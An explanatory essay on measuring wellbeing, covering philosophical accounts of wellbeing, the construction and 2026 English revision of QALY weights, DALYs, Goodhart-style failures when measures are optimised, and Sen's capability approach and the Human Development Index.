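# Measures of wellbeing and how they fail when optimised

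## What a measure of wellbeing is meant to do

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. A measure of wellbeing is a rule that turns facts about a life, or the person's own answers about it, into a number. Governments, charities and researchers use these numbers to track how a population is doing and to choose between policies. In everyday speech, "wellbeing" often means little more than health. Philosophers use the word more broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, health may be part of wellbeing but is hardly all that matters. Wellbeing also differs from moral goodness. Donating to charity may be admirable, whether or not it makes the donor's own life go better.

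Suppose a city has one million pounds to spend on either therapy for people with depression or cash for poor families, but can't fund both. Therapists can count how many patients recover, and the cash programme's staff can work out how far incomes rise, but no arithmetic converts recoveries into pounds of income. The city therefore has to decide how much of one benefit is worth how much of the other. A common measure makes that rate explicit. Dolan, Layard and Metcalfe (2011) suggested in *Measuring Subjective Well-being for Public Policy*, a report for the UK's statistics office, that survey data on wellbeing could be used to rank options across very different areas of policy.

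Without a common measure, people compare the benefits by intuition. The charity evaluator GiveWell, for example, based its comparisons on how many years of doubled consumption are worth as much as saving the life of a child under five. The Happier Lives Institute's *The measurement of wellbeing* (2019) criticises this method for mixing factual disagreements with moral ones. If two people disagree about which of two oddly shaped jars holds more water, they can settle it by measuring the jars. Similarly, once two people share a concept of wellbeing, whether therapy or cash raises it more is a factual question. What is valuable in itself, and how to combine one person's good with another's, are moral questions that no survey can answer.

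The analogy with the jars has a limit, though. Everyone agrees on what water is.

### Three accounts of wellbeing

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) sorted theories of wellbeing into three families, and philosophers still use this division as their standard starting point.

Hedonism holds that wellbeing consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern defender, valued an experience by its duration and intensity, which is already close to a formula. Part of hedonism's appeal is that it seems odd for something to affect how well my life goes if I never feel its effects. The usual objection is Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, in which a machine could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel, without your ever knowing they were unreal. Hedonism implies that plugging in would make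 your life go better, and many people recoil from that. Hedonists can answer that this reaction is itself useful, because people who value activities for their own sake tend to get more pleasure from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism because of this thought experiment alone.

Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he or she wants. The desire has to come true, whether or not the person feels satisfied, so a novelist in the machine who wanted to write a real book has missed out. It is difficult to say which desires matter. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with a fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit ever learning of it. It is hard to believe that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, so some theorists count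 only desires about one's own life.

Even that restriction leaves a problem for theories that add up fulfilled desires, weighted by strength. In another of Parfit's cases, someone injects you with an addictive drug. Each morning you wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you always have one to hand. The drug gives no pleasure, and you feel pain only if you go without. An additive theory implies that the addiction has improved your life, since you have a strong new desire every day and fulfil it. Parfit found this implausible and preferred theories that count only "global" desires, meaning desires about one's life as a whole or some large part of it. Such a theory counts your preference not to be an addict and ignores your daily desires for the drug. A more general objection applies to global theories too. People seem to want friendship because they think it good, whereas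 a desire theory implies that friendship is good for them because they want it.

Objective list theories avoid that reversal. They hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and his examples of bad things include being deceived and losing one's liberty. Critics call such lists élitist because they imply that people can benefit from things they neither enjoy nor want. Someone also has to decide what goes on the list and how much weight each item gets. Rather than choose between the three families, Parfit ended with a composite in which the best life contains things like knowledge and mutual love together with a strong desire for them, and either part alone has little or no value.

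### Which measures go with which account

The four main kinds of measure used in practice are health, capabilities (what people are really free to do and be), life satisfaction (a person's own rating of their life as a whole) and preference satisfaction (how far people get what they want). Health and capabilities fit best with objective list theories. Dolan and colleagues connect these theories with the economist Amartya Sen's work on capabilities and with government targets for schooling and healthcare. Preference satisfaction follows from desire theories. Economists moved towards it partly because choices are easier to observe than pleasure. They came to value benefits by willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up for them.

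Life satisfaction is harder to match to one theory of wellbeing. Dolan and colleagues put it among measures of mental states, next to happiness and worry, which brings it close to hedonism. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) pairs it instead with the global version of desire theory, because I am satisfied with my life to the extent that it goes the way I want overall. A strict hedonist would prefer a moment-by-moment record of feelings, which none of the four kinds of measure quite provides.

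People often believe one account of wellbeing and use a measure that fits another. They treat the measure as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing they care about, as national income often stands in for how well a country's people live. The Happier Lives Institute, for example, set out to measure happiness, defined as a balance of enjoyment over suffering, but recommended measuring life satisfaction instead. It did so because a life satisfaction question takes about 30 seconds to answer, while the diary method for reconstructing a day's feelings takes about 40 minutes, and because researchers had far more data on life satisfaction. *Measuring well‐being for public policy* (Dolan and Peasgood, 2008) proposed three tests for a measure: whether it captures the right concept, whether it does so accurately, and whether policy makers can readily use the result. For a hedonist,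 the diary method captures the right concept better than a life satisfaction question does, but policy makers can use its results less readily.

Dolan and White's *How can measures of subjective well-being be used to inform public policy?* (2007) discusses how reports of mental states could also help governments pursue goals that come from an objective list or from desire theory. An objective list can itself include happiness. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) treats people's feelings and judgements about their lives as one component of wellbeing, to be considered alongside income, health, skills and safety. By 2023 close to 90% of OECD countries were collecting life satisfaction data in national household surveys, so officials can easily obtain it whichever theory of wellbeing they hold.

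How much the choice of proxy matters depends on the question. Someone who is happy, successful, wise and loved does well on every plausible account, but in other cases the measures give different results. A high income has a larger effect on life satisfaction than on day-to-day feeling, and education correlates strongly with life satisfaction but not with day-to-day feeling. The economist Tessa Peasgood compared objective conditions, preference satisfaction and reported wellbeing for the same people in a large British survey. Dolan and colleagues report that the three diverged dramatically for parents, long-distance commuters and people with degrees. A city weighing childcare against a new railway line might therefore reach a different decision depending on which measure it used.

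### From observation to decision

Whatever the account, the route from a measure to a decision has the same five steps.

1. Choose what to observe about each person, such as income, illness or an answer to a survey question.
2. Turn those observations into one number per person.
3. Make sure that the numbers mean the same thing for different people.
4. Add them up.
5. Choose the option with the highest total.

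Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, give the formal version. An outcome *x* assigns each person a bundle of attributes, and a wellbeing measure *w* converts each bundle into a number, on some accounts also using the person's preferences. For *n* people, this produces a list, (*w*₁(*x*), …, *w*ₙ(*x*)), and a further rule ranks such lists. The simplest rule ranks them by their sum, *w*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ(*x*). Since nobody knows exactly what a policy will do, the full procedure treats each policy as a set of possible outcomes with probabilities. Even the bundles are simplified, because a longer description of each life is more accurate but harder to work with. Adler and Decancq know of no rigorous account of how detailed the description should be.

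In principle each number covers a whole lifetime. Much applied work uses yearly units instead, such as the QALY (a year of life weighted by health) and the WELLBY (one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year).

We can see what the later steps require by reducing the city to four people. Ana and Ben have depression, Carla and Dev are poor, and each has an invented score from 0 to 10 on some measure of wellbeing.

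| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither programme | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Therapy | 7 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 22 |
| Cash | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 21 |

Therapy's one-point lead is meaningful only if the scores are cardinal. Ordinal scores give only an order, like finishing places in a race, which show who came first and second but not whether a second or an hour separated them. Cardinal scores also give the size of the gaps, as finishing times do. If the scores above were merely ordinal, anyone could relabel every 3 as a 1, because the order of the levels would stay the same. Therapy's total would then fall to 20 while cash stayed at 21, and the decision would flip even though nothing about the four lives had changed. Totals of ordinal scores therefore can't show which programme does more good.

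Adding also requires comparison between persons, which means being able to say that Carla gains more than Ana, or is worse off than her. Without it, the sum can mislead even if each person's scores are cardinal. Suppose one point on Carla's scale stands for twice as large a change in her life as a point on anyone else's. Her gain of 2 from the cash should count as 4. The total gain from cash is then 5, against 4 from therapy, so the decision flips again.

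Many economists came to think they could do without such comparisons. Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that predicting what a person will do requires only a stable set of preferences, without measuring the person's wellbeing or comparing it with anyone else's. That is a good point about prediction, but it doesn't help the city choose between Ana and Carla. Adler and Decancq defend comparison with what they call the Same History Principle, under which two people with the same attributes and preferences are equally well off. The principle is hard to deny, but real people are rarely so alike, and most of the difficulty is in extending the comparison to people who differ.

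### Whether the number can be trusted

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results in the same circumstances, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to. The Happier Lives Institute illustrates both with bathroom scales. Scales that show a random number each time are unreliable. Working scales are reliable and a valid measure of weight, but they would not be a valid measure of height.

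Researchers can estimate reliability by asking the same people again. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) describes a study that asked people a life satisfaction question twice within an hour-long interview. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Studies that followed people over many years put the reliability of such single questions between about 0.67 and 0.75, so roughly a quarter to a third of the variation in answers is noise. This is a serious problem when judging one person, but it matters much less for averages over thousands of people, because random errors largely cancel.

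Validity is harder to establish, and a larger sample does not help if the measure captures the wrong thing. Height can be checked with a tape measure, but, as Lucas points out, there is no such standard for a person's own view of their life, so researchers look for agreement with other evidence. People's reports of their own wellbeing correlate at about 0.42 with reports by others who know them, and low life satisfaction predicts suicide. These checks show that the answers contain real information about how people's lives are going, but they cannot show that a one-point rise always means the same improvement, which adding scores together requires.

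How accurate a measure needs to be depends on its use. Dolan and colleagues distinguish between monitoring progress, informing policy design and appraising policies, and they recommend more detailed measures for appraisal. An official monitoring a national average can compare it with other figures and investigate why it changed. Optimisation relies much more heavily on the measure because it means searching for the option that scores highest, as the city would if it ranked two hundred proposals by total wellbeing and funded the top one. An option can come top because it helps people most or because the measure overstates how much it helps, and officials can't tell which from the score alone. This is one explanation for Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once it becomes a target.

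## Health: how QALYs and DALYs are built

Of all measures of wellbeing, public bodies use health measures most directly to decide how to spend money. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new medicines the National Health Service (NHS) should pay for, and it expresses their benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. The calculation needs a weight for every state of health, so the result depends heavily on who sets the weights and how.

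### Building a QALY

Patients first describe their health on the EQ-5D questionnaire. It has five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities (such as work or housework), pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the current version, the EQ-5D-5L, patients choose one of five levels for each dimension, from no problems (1) to extreme problems (5). Their answers form a five-digit profile. Someone with the profile 21232 has slight problems with walking, none with washing and dressing, slight problems with usual activities, moderate pain and slight anxiety. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible profiles, from 11111, which counts as full health, to 55555. An older version, the EQ-5D-3L, has three levels for each dimension and so 3⁵ = 243 profiles.

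A profile only describes a state of health, so someone still has to judge how bad moderate pain is compared with, say, trouble walking. Researchers usually ask members of the public to do this using a task called time trade-off, which Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2019) describe in *Cultural Values*. An interviewer asks whether you would prefer ten years in some state of health or ten years in full health. You will presumably choose full health, so the interviewer offers fewer healthy years until the two options seem equally good to you. If that happens at seven years, your value for the state is 7/10, or 0.7.

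Some states seem so bad that people would rather die at once than spend ten years in them. For these, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten bad ones and asks how many healthy years alone would be as good as both periods together. If the answer is *x* and the state's value is *v*, then 10 + 10*v* = *x*, so *v* = (*x* − 10)/10. A person who answers six values the state at −0.4. The lowest possible answer is zero, so *v* can't fall below −1. An older version of the task, which had no such floor, compared immediate death with *y* years in the state followed by 10 − *y* healthy years. A person who thought one bad year followed by nine healthy ones was only as good as immediate death gave the state a value of −9. Researchers then had to rescale such answers to a narrower range, so the lowest weights depend partly on how they designed the task.

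The arithmetic also depends on each year mattering equally to the person answering. If a mother refuses to give up any time with her young children, her answer will imply that an illness doesn't reduce her quality of life, however much it hurts.

Nobody could value all 3,125 states in an interview, so for the new British weights, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, had 1,200 adults each value ten states from a selection of 102. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much to deduct from 1 for each level of each dimension. These deductions give a weight for every state, including those no participant valued, and the full table of weights is called a value set.

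Each country can have its own value set. Sultana, Chiu and colleagues (2026) collected the deductions for many poorer countries in *Valuation of EQ-5D Health States for Adults*. Here is the profile 21232 with two of those value sets:

| Answer | Deduction in Vietnam | Deduction in Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility: slight problems | 0.069 | 0.179 |
| Self-care: no problems | 0 | 0 |
| Usual activities: slight problems | 0.046 | 0.073 |
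| Pain or discomfort: moderate | 0.152 | 0.239 |
| Anxiety or depression: slight | 0.064 | 0.084 |
| **Weight (1 minus the deductions)** | **0.669** | **0.425** |

The last step is to multiply the weight by time. Suppose a patient would live ten years at a weight of 0.6 without treatment, or 6 QALYs. With treatment she lives twelve years at 0.8, or 9.6 QALYs. The gain is 3.6 QALYs, and if the treatment costs an extra £100,000, each QALY costs about £27,800. (NICE also counts later costs and benefits for less, which this example ignores.) Of the gain, 2 QALYs come from improving the ten years she would have lived anyway, and 1.6 from the two extra years. Changing the weights can increase one of these parts while reducing the other.

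### The DALY

A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) measures a loss of health, so a good programme is one that averts DALYs. The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates the damage done by different diseases, uses this formula:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

Years of life lost are the additional years a person could have expected to live when they died, according to a standard life table. Years lived with disability are the years spent with a condition, multiplied by a disability weight. The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death, the reverse of the QALY scale. If a man lives for ten years with a disease weighted at 0.2 and then dies of it 25 years early, the loss is 10 × 0.2 + 25 = 27 DALYs.

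In the 1990s, panels of health professionals set the disability weights. For the 2010 edition, researchers surveyed more than 30,000 people through interviews in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and through an online questionnaire. Participants read short descriptions of two imaginary people and chose the healthier one. The researchers took stronger agreement among participants to mean a larger difference in severity between the two conditions.

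Such comparisons show how far apart conditions are from each other, but not how far they are from death. So the researchers also asked online participants to compare preventing 1,000 deaths with preventing a larger number of cases of a lifelong illness. If preventing 5,000 cases seems just as good, the illness gets a weight of 1,000/5,000, or 0.2.

Being healthier is different from having a better life. A deaf woman may count as less healthy than her hearing neighbour and still have the better life. The DALY's weights are therefore supposed to measure health alone, whereas in time trade-off, people say which life they would rather have.

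### What happened when England changed its weights

In 2026 England changed both the price it will pay for a QALY and the weights used to calculate one. NICE had generally accepted a medicine if it cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY gained (NICE, 2025). The government raised this range to £25,000 to £35,000 from April 2026. NICE already recommended 91% of the medicines it evaluated, around 70 a year, and expected the change to add three to five approvals each year.

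The threshold is a political decision. The government raised it partly to support the pharmaceutical industry, and no survey had found that people valued a QALY more than before. A higher threshold can also reduce total health if the money comes out of other care. The economist Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the NHS gained a QALY for roughly every extra £13,000 it spent. If that is still about right, funding a medicine costing £35,000 per QALY could displace more than twice as much health as it adds.

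Until 2026 NICE used a value set for the EQ-5D-3L from the 1990s, and converted answers from the newer EQ-5D-5L to fit it. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017) had produced a set for the EQ-5D-5L in *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, based on 996 people in England, but NICE declined to use it after independent reviewers raised concerns about the data and the modelling. Rowen and colleagues conducted their study to replace that set, and a separate team checked the data throughout. The new set gives more weight to anxiety or depression and to usual activities than the 1990s set did. NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new set.

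Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) found, in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, that the weights between the worst possible state and full health are higher and closer together in the new British set than in the old one. The value of the worst state barely changed, from −0.594 to −0.567. In the old set, any profile with an extreme problem lost 0.269 on top of the ordinary deductions, which affected 211 of the 243 profiles.

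A new value set could change the result for the patient who gained 3.6 QALYs. If it raised her weight without treatment from 0.6 to 0.7 and her weight with treatment from 0.8 to 0.85, the two extra years would be worth 1.7 QALYs instead of 1.6, but the improvement in the first ten years would be worth 1.5 instead of 2. Her total gain would fall to 3.2 QALYs and the cost per QALY would rise to £31,250, even though the treatment's effect on her had not changed.

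Biz and colleagues recalculated 39 decisions that NICE had published between 2016 and 2024. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), the evidence review for the change, gives these median results:

| Type of medicine | Decisions | Change in QALYs gained | Change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other conditions, longer life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other conditions, no longer life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

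The medicines that look less cost-effective under the new weights treat conditions such as migraine, ulcerative colitis and plaque psoriasis, which make life worse but do not usually shorten it. The median change would raise the estimated cost of such a medicine from £20,000 per QALY to almost £32,000. The upper end of NICE's threshold rose by only 17%, which does not make up for the effect of the new weights on these patients. Cancer medicines benefit from both the new weights and the higher threshold.

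NICE cautions that 11 decisions are a small sample. It adds that most of these medicines produced very small QALY gains, so a modest price cut could bring the cost per QALY back down, and it does not expect patients to lose much access. That forecast rests on confidential prices, which outsiders can't check. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), whose members would have to cut those prices, reports a less optimistic forecast. The ABPI's analysis of 71 appraisals found that patients could lose access to some medicines. Decisions under the new weights will show who is right, but the recalculation already shows that changing the weights can change a treatment's apparent value by more than half.

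### Whose values count

NICE requires the weights to come from a representative sample of the public, most of whom have never been in the health states they are judging. The usual argument for this is that the public pays for the health service and anyone might need it. Patients who know how NICE will use their answers also have an interest in making their condition look as serious as possible.

Patients often rate life with their condition, such as life on dialysis, higher than the public does. They may know better, because healthy people picture the shock of falling ill and overlook how much of ordinary life continues. Patients also adapt, by learning new skills or finding other things to enjoy. If adapting has made their lives better, their higher score is correct, but the score may hide a real loss if they have merely stopped hoping for things they can no longer do, and the rating alone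 doesn't show which has happened.

Using patients' values wouldn't always help patients either. Suppose the public rates life with a condition at 0.4 and patients rate it at 0.6. By the public's values, a cure gains 0.6 QALYs a year, and keeping someone alive with the condition gains 0.4. By the patients' values, a cure gains 0.4 and keeping someone alive gains 0.6. Switching to patients' values would therefore help patients whose lives are in danger but disadvantage those waiting for a cure.

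Even among the public, the answer depends on what the interviewer asks. A time trade-off asks people to imagine their own health, while other surveys ask them as citizens how the health service should set its priorities. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, by the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, describes a conflict between the two. When asked about care at the end of life, many people would put improving patients' quality of life ahead of extending their lives. But the new value set, built from personal choices, tends to favour medicines that extend life. The two results are compatible, since what people want for themselves may differ from what they think is fair. But a health service that bases its calculations on personal choices can't claim to be following the public's views on how to set priorities.

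QALYs don't fit neatly into one account of wellbeing. The questionnaire's designers chose a fixed list of five things that matter, as an objective list theorist might. The weights come from preferences, but those of people imagining someone else's situation.

### Weights in different countries

Value sets also differ widely between other countries, as they do between Vietnam and Iran in the table above. Roudijk and colleagues report that 5% of health states fell below zero, meaning worse than being dead, in England's earlier value set, compared with 35% in Indonesia's. Among the poorer countries that Sultana and colleagues reviewed, the share ranged from 5.4% in the Philippines to 53.6% in Iran.

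Roudijk and colleagues could not confirm that culture, an obvious explanation, accounts for the differences between countries. In 28 valuation studies, they measured the gap between the values each participant gave to mild and severe states. The differences between countries were just as large after they took account of national attitudes to matters such as religion, authority and trust, and age, sex and education did not explain them either. A finer measure of culture might explain more, since theirs had only two dimensions.

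Some of the variation may come from the task itself. Researchers in Egypt and India discarded hundreds of interviews, and Sultana and colleagues list religious beliefs and poor understanding among the reasons. A person who believes that only God decides how long people live may refuse to trade away any years. The Egyptian team also replaced the standard practice example, living in a wheelchair, with migraine. National value sets probably reflect both real differences in what people want and differences in how they handled a strange question, and nobody has cleanly separated the two.

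The problem starts before anyone applies a value set. In *Is EQ-5D-5L Full Health Universal?*, Wen, Pangestu and colleagues compared the answers of more than 67,000 people in 15 countries. In Canada 20.3% reported no problems on any of the five dimensions, compared with 47.5% in Japan. The Japanese sample might have been healthier, so the researchers adjusted for illnesses, behaviour, use of healthcare and social background. The gap narrowed but remained large, at 26.2% in Canada and 42.7% in Japan. The adjustment can't capture every difference in health, but the result suggests that people in different countries draw the line between "no problems" and "slight problems" in different places, a difficulty that also affects life satisfaction scores.

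Values also change over time. *Is There a Shelf Life for EQ-5D Value Sets* (2026) compares early and recent studies in China and Singapore. Between 2012 and 2023, the lowest value in the Chinese set fell from −0.339 to −0.541, and the largest deduction moved from mobility to pain. In Singapore, the largest deduction moved from anxiety or depression to pain within about a decade. Better interviewing methods and changes in the population may explain part of the shift. Still, a programme that looked like good value with an old set might not with a new one, and until 2026 England was using weights from the 1990s.

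The DALY uses the same disability weights in every country. A charity can therefore compare programmes in Peru and Tanzania without one looking better merely because people there gave different answers in an interview. The surveys behind the weights found broadly similar judgements across countries, although agreement was weaker in Bangladesh. But a common weight also assumes that a condition is equally bad wherever the person lives. Losing a leg affects an office worker in a city with lifts and good prosthetics differently from a farmer who has neither. Common weights are sensible for comparing disease across the world, but they leave out much of what determines how an illness affects a particular person.

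### What happens when you maximise the formula

An official or computer program whose only goal was to buy as many QALYs as possible would ignore any benefit that doesn't show up in the patient's health. If treating a father's depression let him return to work and look after his children, his own improvement would count, but his wages and his children's happiness would not. NICE can include effects on the health of carers, but a review of its work up to 2022 found that only 4% of its standard appraisals of medicines had done so. The UK government's *NHS patients get faster access to medicines under new pilots* (2026) announces a trial of counting productivity benefits, such as enabling patients to return to work. This would correct one omission, but it could make treating people with well-paid jobs look better than treating pensioners.

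Even some health benefits would not be counted. Nearly a third of the people in the 15-country study reported no problems on any of the five dimensions. This is the best possible profile, 11111, so no treatment can raise their score. If one of them has poor hearing or sleeps badly, curing the problem gains no QALYs unless it also lengthens their life.

A more serious objection concerns disability. Suppose two people have the same deadly infection and treatment would give each of them ten more years. One would return to full health. The other uses a wheelchair and would return to a health state weighted 0.7. Saving the first gains 10 QALYs and saving the second gains 7, so anyone maximising QALYs with one dose left would give it to the first. In 1987 the philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because the disabled person has already been unlucky once and is now given lower priority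 for treatment as a result.

Defenders of the QALY reasonably reply that if a year with paralysis counted as much as a year in full health, preventing or curing paralysis would gain nothing. Anyone who wants the health service to pay for spinal surgery therefore needs to give life with paralysis a weight below 1. Peter Singer and colleagues argued in 1995 that self-interested people who didn't know whether they would be disabled would choose the rule that gives them the most quality-adjusted years on average. Others answer that NICE compares treatments for groups of patients and never ranks individual patients, and that its committees can take equality into account.

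These replies don't fully answer the objection. Some conditions leave all their patients with a lasting disability, so comparing groups makes no difference. If life with a muscle-wasting disease has a weight of 0.4, a medicine that gives a patient an extra year gains 0.4 QALYs. At £35,000 per QALY it is worth at most £14,000, while a medicine that gives someone else a year of full health is worth £35,000. The argument about curing paralysis also doesn't show that an agency must use the same weight to value cures and extra years of life. It could use 0.7 to value a cure and still count every year of life saved as 1.

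The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses medicines, reports a measure along these lines next to the QALY. It gives every added year of life the same value, whatever the patient's disability. The drawback is that a medicine that adds a year in severe pain scores the same as one that adds a comfortable year. A better questionnaire cannot settle which of these mistakes is worse, because that is a question about fairness.

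Another option for a company that wants its medicine approved is to pick the value set that best suits its product, if it is free to choose. *Comparing the EQ-5D-5L utility index based on value sets of different countries* applies several value sets to the same 313 patients. Their average weight was 0.622 with the Dutch set and 0.818 with the Uruguayan one. An extra year of life for these patients is therefore worth about 30% more with the Uruguayan set, while restoring them to full health is worth about twice as much with the Dutch one. Some countries have more than one value set, so a company may have a choice even without using another country's set.

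NICE limits the problem by requiring the same questionnaire and value set in all its standard analyses, but companies could still aim for other cutoffs and exceptions in its rules. NICE multiplies the QALYs gained by 1.2 if patients stand to lose at least 12 QALYs to their condition, and by 1.7 if they stand to lose at least 18. A medicine can also qualify based on the proportion of their QALYs that patients stand to lose. Near one of these cutoffs, a slightly more pessimistic forecast of how patients would fare without the medicine can raise its measured benefit by a fifth or more. For medicines that treat ultra-rare diseases, NICE uses a threshold of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, so getting a medicine into that category can affect NICE's decision more than how much the medicine helps patients. NICE also accepts other questionnaires when there is evidence that the EQ-5D doesn't suit a condition.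 This exception is necessary for patients whose symptoms the EQ-5D's five dimensions miss, but it also gives companies a reason to argue that their medicine qualifies.

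## Capabilities: measuring what people are free to do and be

The DALY uses the same weights for everyone, so it leaves out differences in people's circumstances. Amartya Sen made these differences central to his account of wellbeing. In a 1979 lecture, *Equality of What?*, he argued that we should compare lives by what people are actually able to do and be. This became known as the capability approach.

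### Functionings, capabilities and a bicycle

A functioning is something a person is or does, such as being well nourished or cycling to work. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning, and a person's capability set contains all the combinations of functionings open to them.

Sen explains the idea with a bicycle. Whether this resource gives its owner mobility depends on what Sen calls conversion factors, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) sorts into three groups. Personal factors include whether the owner has learned to ride, social factors include whether her neighbours tolerate women on bicycles, and environmental factors include the state of the roads. What people can do with their income depends on such factors too. A wheelchair user who earns as much as her neighbour has to pay for the wheelchair first, and even then she can't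 enter a building that has only stairs.

Measuring pleasure doesn't solve the problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* points out that a person without legs might be delighted by a bicycle and still have no transport.

Even functionings don't show what a person was free to choose. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may be equally malnourished, but only the one who is fasting has the capability to be well nourished, because that person could eat and has chosen not to.

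A capability also requires the means to act, not just permission. If the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and a woman has no way of getting there, she has the right to vote but not the capability. It also matters which options a person can combine. A poor single parent in a country with little public support may be able to take a job that feeds her children or stay at home and look after them, but not both. A list of her options would include each of these, but her capability set contains no life in which the children are both fed and looked after.

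Anyone who measures capabilities has to judge which options are valuable, because counting options does not measure freedom. A tenth brand of washing powder adds an option but almost no freedom. Eradicating malaria from a region adds no options and removes one, that of living where the disease is present, but Sen counts it as a gain in capability because the lives open to people there are better.

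### When people are content with too little

Sen objected to avoiding that judgement by asking people how satisfied they are, because people often adjust to hardship by wanting less. In 1985 he described landless labourers, exhausted servants and subdued housewives who "come to terms with their respective predicaments". Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. They distort measures of both desire and happiness, whether the wants shrank on their own or someone deliberately shaped them.

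Suppose Asha never went to school and rates her life at 7 out of 10, while Tom, a graduate disappointed with his career, rates his at 5. An official who went by these ratings would help Tom first, and might record no benefit from teaching Asha to read, since she never missed it. Her rating could even fall if she read about what other women are allowed to do.

The usual reply is that overriding what people say about their own lives is paternalistic. An economist who tells Asha that her preferences have adapted is claiming to know her life better than she does. She would also struggle to disprove the claim, because the economist can explain away any contentment she reports. And people often have good reasons for changing what they want, as some patients do when they adapt to an illness.

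A report of misery is good evidence that something is wrong, but a report of contentment is weaker evidence that nothing is. What people do when a new option appears is more informative. If a literacy class opens nearby and Asha joins it, her earlier contentment didn't mean that she had no use for reading.

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum prefer capabilities to functionings partly to avoid paternalism. A government that opens the class and lets Asha decide whether to attend has not overridden her wishes. Some paternalism remains, though, because someone decided to spend the money on a literacy class when the village might have preferred a temple.

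### Who writes the list

Nussbaum proposes ten central capabilities:

1. living a life of normal length
2. bodily health
3. bodily integrity, which includes safety from violence
4. using one's senses, imagination and thought
5. emotional attachment
6. practical reason, meaning the ability to form and question a plan for one's life
7. affiliation with other people
8. living with concern for other species and nature
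9. play
10. control over one's political and material environment

Nussbaum wants constitutions to guarantee everyone a threshold level of each of the ten capabilities. More of one does not make up for falling short on another, so a high income can't compensate a woman for being unsafe at home. This stops governments from trading away people's basic freedoms, but it gives little guidance to a government that can't afford to bring everyone up to all ten thresholds.

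Sen refuses to fix a list of capabilities. He thinks the people concerned should choose what to value, through public discussion and democratic decisions, and that philosophers can only offer them arguments. People can agree on some choices without agreeing on exact weights. Suppose four people think a unit of literacy is worth ½, ⅓, ¼ and ⅕ as much as a unit of health. All four will prefer two units of health and one of literacy to one unit of health and two of literacy. But they will disagree when choosing between three units of literacy and one of health.

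Critics answer that without a list, nobody can say what a just society should aim for or when it is failing. Sen's own argument raises a further difficulty, because people whose expectations have shrunk also take part in the public discussion and may ask for too little. Hearing from others might raise their expectations, but only if they can speak and listen freely. Nussbaum's list doesn't depend on what people currently want, but she has to explain why they should accept it.

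The development researcher Sabina Alkire has tried to combine the two approaches by using a short list of broad categories, such as knowledge and play, to prompt local discussions in which people decide what matters to them. When she used these discussions to assess charity projects in Pakistan, even very poor participants valued not only material gains but also religion and social participation, which an outside expert could easily have left off the list.

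### The Human Development Index

The best-known number from this tradition is the Human Development Index (HDI), which Sen and the economist Mahbub ul Haq developed in 1990 for the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). Sen thought it crude, but Haq persuaded him that only a single number could compete with national income for attention.

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* defines the HDI as a summary of achievements in three areas: a long and healthy life, knowledge and a decent standard of living. Each area gets an index between 0 and 1. For health, 0 corresponds to a life expectancy of 20 years and 1 to 85 years, so a country with a life expectancy of 75 scores (75 − 20)/(85 − 20), or about 0.85. The education index averages one figure for the schooling adults have had and another for the schooling children can expect. The income index uses the logarithm of national income per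 person, so each doubling of income adds the same amount to the index.

The HDI is the geometric mean of the three indices, which is the cube root of their product. A country with indices of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8 scores 0.635, below their ordinary average of 0.667. This penalty for uneven results gives some protection against neglecting one area.

The HDI does measure more than national income. In UNDP's 2025 table, Kuwait scores 0.852 and Georgia 0.844, although Kuwait's income per person is almost three times Georgia's. People in Kuwait also live about six years longer, but adults in Georgia have had 12.7 years of schooling on average, compared with 7.6 in Kuwait.

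However, the HDI does not measure freedom. UNDP calls human development "a process of enlarging people's choices", but two of the index's components measure functionings and the third, income, is a resource. The score does not depend on whether people can criticise their government or leave a violent marriage.

The economist Martin Ravallion has criticised the trade-offs that the HDI implies. Any formula that combines income with length of life puts a price on a year of life, even if its designers didn't intend it. In a country where life expectancy is 60 and income per person is $1,000 a year, one more year of life expectancy raises the HDI as much as an extra $59 of annual income per person would. In a country where life expectancy is 80 and income is $50,000, the equivalent is about $5,500.

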